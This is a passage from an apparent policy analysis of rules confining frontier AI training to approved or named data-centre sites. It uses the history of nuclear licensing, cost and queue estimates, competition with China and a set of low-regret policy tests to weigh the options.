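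When the monopoly ended, the Commission's contractors had years of expertise that nobody else had been able to acquire, and Brownell described the fear that they would dominate the industry before newcomers could enter. Congress therefore made licences non-exclusive, let the Commission require owners to share certain important patents for the first five years, and gave the Attorney General up to 90 days to advise on whether a commercial licence would harm competition. Brownell thought these safeguards were adequate. But until 1970 the Commission licensed power reactors as research projects, and those licences did not require the Attorney General's review.

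Licensing also left companies uncertain about whether they could use what they built. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a permit that let a company build a reactor about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit, but not operate it. Unions argued that the Commission should have settled the safety question before construction. The Court upheld the permit. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions, the Commission would be under pressure to let it operate the reactor. A certifier of AI data centres would face the same pressure from an owner who had spent billions.

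This history is fairly good evidence against a lasting state monopoly on frontier training. Congress ended the nuclear monopoly because of foreign competition and commercial promise, and frontier AI already has both. A monopoly on AI training would also have to displace some of the world's richest companies, whereas no private nuclear power industry existed in 1946.

The nuclear precedent is weaker evidence that licensing would be enough. Congress could open power reactors to private firms while keeping weapons in government hands because a power station and a bomb are different products. AI may not be separable in this way, since the weights used to answer customers' questions may be the same ones that could help someone attack a power grid.

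### Existing sites, delays and queues

There seems to be no public estimate of the cost of bringing an existing AI campus up to the highest security levels. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. As a rough guess, if extra security added 20 per cent to the $14 billion, the total cost would rise by $2.8 billion, or about 6 per cent.

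Closing the campus to secure it could cost more than the security work itself. If the hardware lasts five years, it loses about $6 billion in value a year, so a six-month closure would waste $3 billion. Owners could avoid much of this loss by converting one building at a time. New sites should be cheaper to secure than existing ones, which is a reason to publish the standard well before enforcing it.

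Under a named-site rule, the owner of an unlisted campus might never get it approved, and would probably receive no compensation.

A delay in approval wastes chips in the same way. In the earlier example, inspectors approved the Ohio campus 90 days late. Its 120,000 chips would cost about $3.75 billion at 2025 prices. If they lost value evenly over five years, they would lose about $185 million during the delay. The loss would be much smaller if the chips could run finished models in the meantime. Inspectors could also check the campus in stages during construction, although that would create the momentum toward approval that worried Justice Douglas.

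Queues would be a bigger problem, mainly under a named-site rule. The largest site in May 2026 could complete about 19 training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year if it did nothing else. Epoch AI's projections imply an average of about 57 new models a year trained with more than 10^26 FLOP between 2027 and 2030. If each used as much compute as Grok 4, they would fully occupy three sites of that size.

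Expanding the listed sites might not be enough. Capacity at the largest site has been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, each new frontier run would take longer at the listed sites:

5 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 1.5 times as long every year

If developers wanted more computing time than the designated facilities could supply, someone would have to decide who went first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set a vague rule for a similar problem. When researchers asked for more nuclear material than was available, the Atomic Energy Commission was to prefer work likely to advance basic research, peaceful uses of atomic energy, or the country's economic and military strength. Officials could justify almost any order of priority on those grounds. An auction would be more predictable but would favour the richest developers.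 A better rule might give each qualified developer a minimum share of the computing time and auction the rest.

### Newcomers and researchers

Belfield argues that rules for frontier training exclude few people beyond those who already can't afford it. He wrote in 2024 that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the money for the training runs he expected by 2030. He also thought compliance would cost a small fraction of what a developer spends on a frontier model.

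This is a reasonable answer while the threshold stays near the frontier. It does not work for the threshold of 10^24 FLOP that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. A cluster of 320 H100s, costing about $10 million, could pass that threshold in three months, and many start-ups and some universities could afford one. An exemption for small runs would protect them, but only while governments did not change the threshold, and it might not cover academics who adapt large open models.

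Shared access could help with both problems. If a site with 760,000 H100-equivalents reserved 5 per cent of its capacity for universities and new companies, they would have 38,000, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in about 76 days. Few of them could otherwise run experiments that large.

Defenders of location rules can reply that expensive conduct rules also protect incumbents. Suppose audits, evaluations and security staff cost $50 million a year regardless of a developer's size. That is half a per cent of a $10 billion budget but a fifth of a $250 million one. Legislators have tried to limit this effect by tying the heaviest duties to revenue or spending, as in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. But a small developer exempt from those duties can end up with a dangerous model and weak protection.

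Shared sites could make security cheaper for newcomers, because several tenants could split the cost of guards and shielding. Without them, a conduct rule demanding the highest level of protection from every developer might force a start-up to build its own high-security facility. A location rule could provide this saving, but start-ups could also rent space at shared sites under a conduct rule.

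Early nuclear power suggests that open licensing may not be enough to keep an expensive industry competitive. Brownell noted that experimental reactors cost so much that companies formed joint ventures to build them, which raised antitrust questions even though anyone qualified could apply for a license.

### Power and fewer targets

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that a company whose internal models become much better than those available to the public might gain a large economic advantage, or a more specific one in hacking or persuasion. They call this risk speculative. A leader in The Economist, republished by Mint in the summer of 2026, argued that if regulators held back several generations of powerful models, the few people with access would gain great power and the eventual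 release would be chaotic.

Both warnings are about access to finished models, so they are not direct objections to a rule on where training happens. They apply most strongly to a single operator, which would control the training and could also decide who used the resulting models. A rule requiring training to happen at approved sites need not affect who may use a model.

Having several approved operators would reduce this danger, because a developer could leave a hostile one. A fire or a mistaken closure at one site also would not stop all frontier training. However, the risk of theft would be greater, because more sites would hold weights. Two or three operators, each with its own site and different models, might be a tolerable compromise. Developers would have to be free to choose between them, because otherwise each operator would have a monopoly over its own share of developers.

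### Competition with China

A person who thinks frontier AI is very dangerous can still argue, on competition grounds, that an American location rule would make matters worse.

The argument that a safety rule passed by Congress would reduce safety depends on the American lead being short. The Economist's leader in Mint put China's best models only months behind and noted that most are open-weight, so anyone can run or alter them. It said that chip shortages and efforts to prevent distillation might delay Chinese developers by months, or a year at most. An American rule would not bind those developers. If it slowed American companies, more of the world's frontier models would come from places the rule did not cover, and copies would be available to everyone. The United States would also lose time to test its own models and prepare defences, because a developer with a six-month lead can pause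 for two months, while one with no lead may feel that it cannot.

The events of 1954 give the argument some historical support, since Congress loosened its nuclear monopoly partly because other countries were catching up. It is weaker against an approved-site rule, which could protect the lead if it prevented theft and caused little delay. A simple model shows the trade-off:

expected lead = (1 − chance of theft) × (lead − delay)

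Suppose the lead is six months, a theft would erase it, and confinement would reduce the chance of theft to 5 per cent. If confinement caused a delay of 45 days, the expected lead would be about 4.3 months. For confinement to preserve more of the lead than no protection, the chance of theft would otherwise have to be above 29 per cent. If the delay were two weeks, the break-even chance would be about 13 per cent.

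Nobody knows the chance of theft, so this cannot settle the dispute. It also compares confinement only with doing nothing. A conduct rule requiring the same security would preserve more of the lead by avoiding the wait for a certificate, unless only a government site could provide it. Neither rule would stop distillation.

Reciprocal limits would answer the competition argument more directly. China and the United States could each list their own training sites and admit the other's inspectors, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear tests. The Institute for Progress recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them, which falls well short of an agreement to confine training. Such an agreement would also have to address open-weight models, because neither government could recall copies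 already on other people's computers.

The Economist's editorial advised other countries to build up their own AI sectors and ensure their businesses could switch to non-American models on non-American data centres. If the US government controlled every lawful site for frontier training in the United States, its allies would have even more reason to do this, and any agreement would have to include more countries.

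### The tests for low-regret policy

The Institute for Progress proposes five tests for whether a policy would be worth having even if the risks turned out to be small. It wrote them for policies on using AI to automate AI research, but they also suit rules about training sites. The table applies them to rules with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Test | Approved-site rule | Named-site rule |
|---|---|---|
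| Target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Partly passes, since compute is a rough proxy for danger | Partly passes, but a harmless run caught by mistake faces a much greater burden |
| Minimise any slowdown in the spread of existing AI, and ideally speed it up | Passes if uncertified sites can still serve customers | Probably passes, since unlisted sites would have more chips for customers |
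| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely | May pass, because protection against theft is useful anyway | Fails if it leaves expensive sites unsuitable for their main purpose |
| Avoid putting more cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage | Favours developers that already have good security; approval delays could hurt the country | Fails if other countries do not adopt similar limits |
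| Avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse | Depends on clear criteria, appeals and fair access | Fails unless the law tightly limits who controls the list |

These results depend on how each rule is implemented. An approved-site rule with a slow certifier and only one or two certified landlords would fail the last three tests, much as a named-site rule would. A named-site rule that added any secure building on request would do better, but would in practice be an approved-site rule.

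Named sites do surprisingly well on the second test. The Institute for Progress wants developers to be ready to shift chips and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers and building applications. A named-site rule would push the owners of unlisted sites in the same direction, but based on where the chips were rather than how risky the research was.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their report, Fist and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of slowing frontier AI would outweigh the costs, particularly if governments implemented the rules badly. They warn that a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Their recommendations include a government facility for testing ways to protect model weights, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are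 doing. Both would help a government find out whether designated facilities work before requiring anyone to use them.
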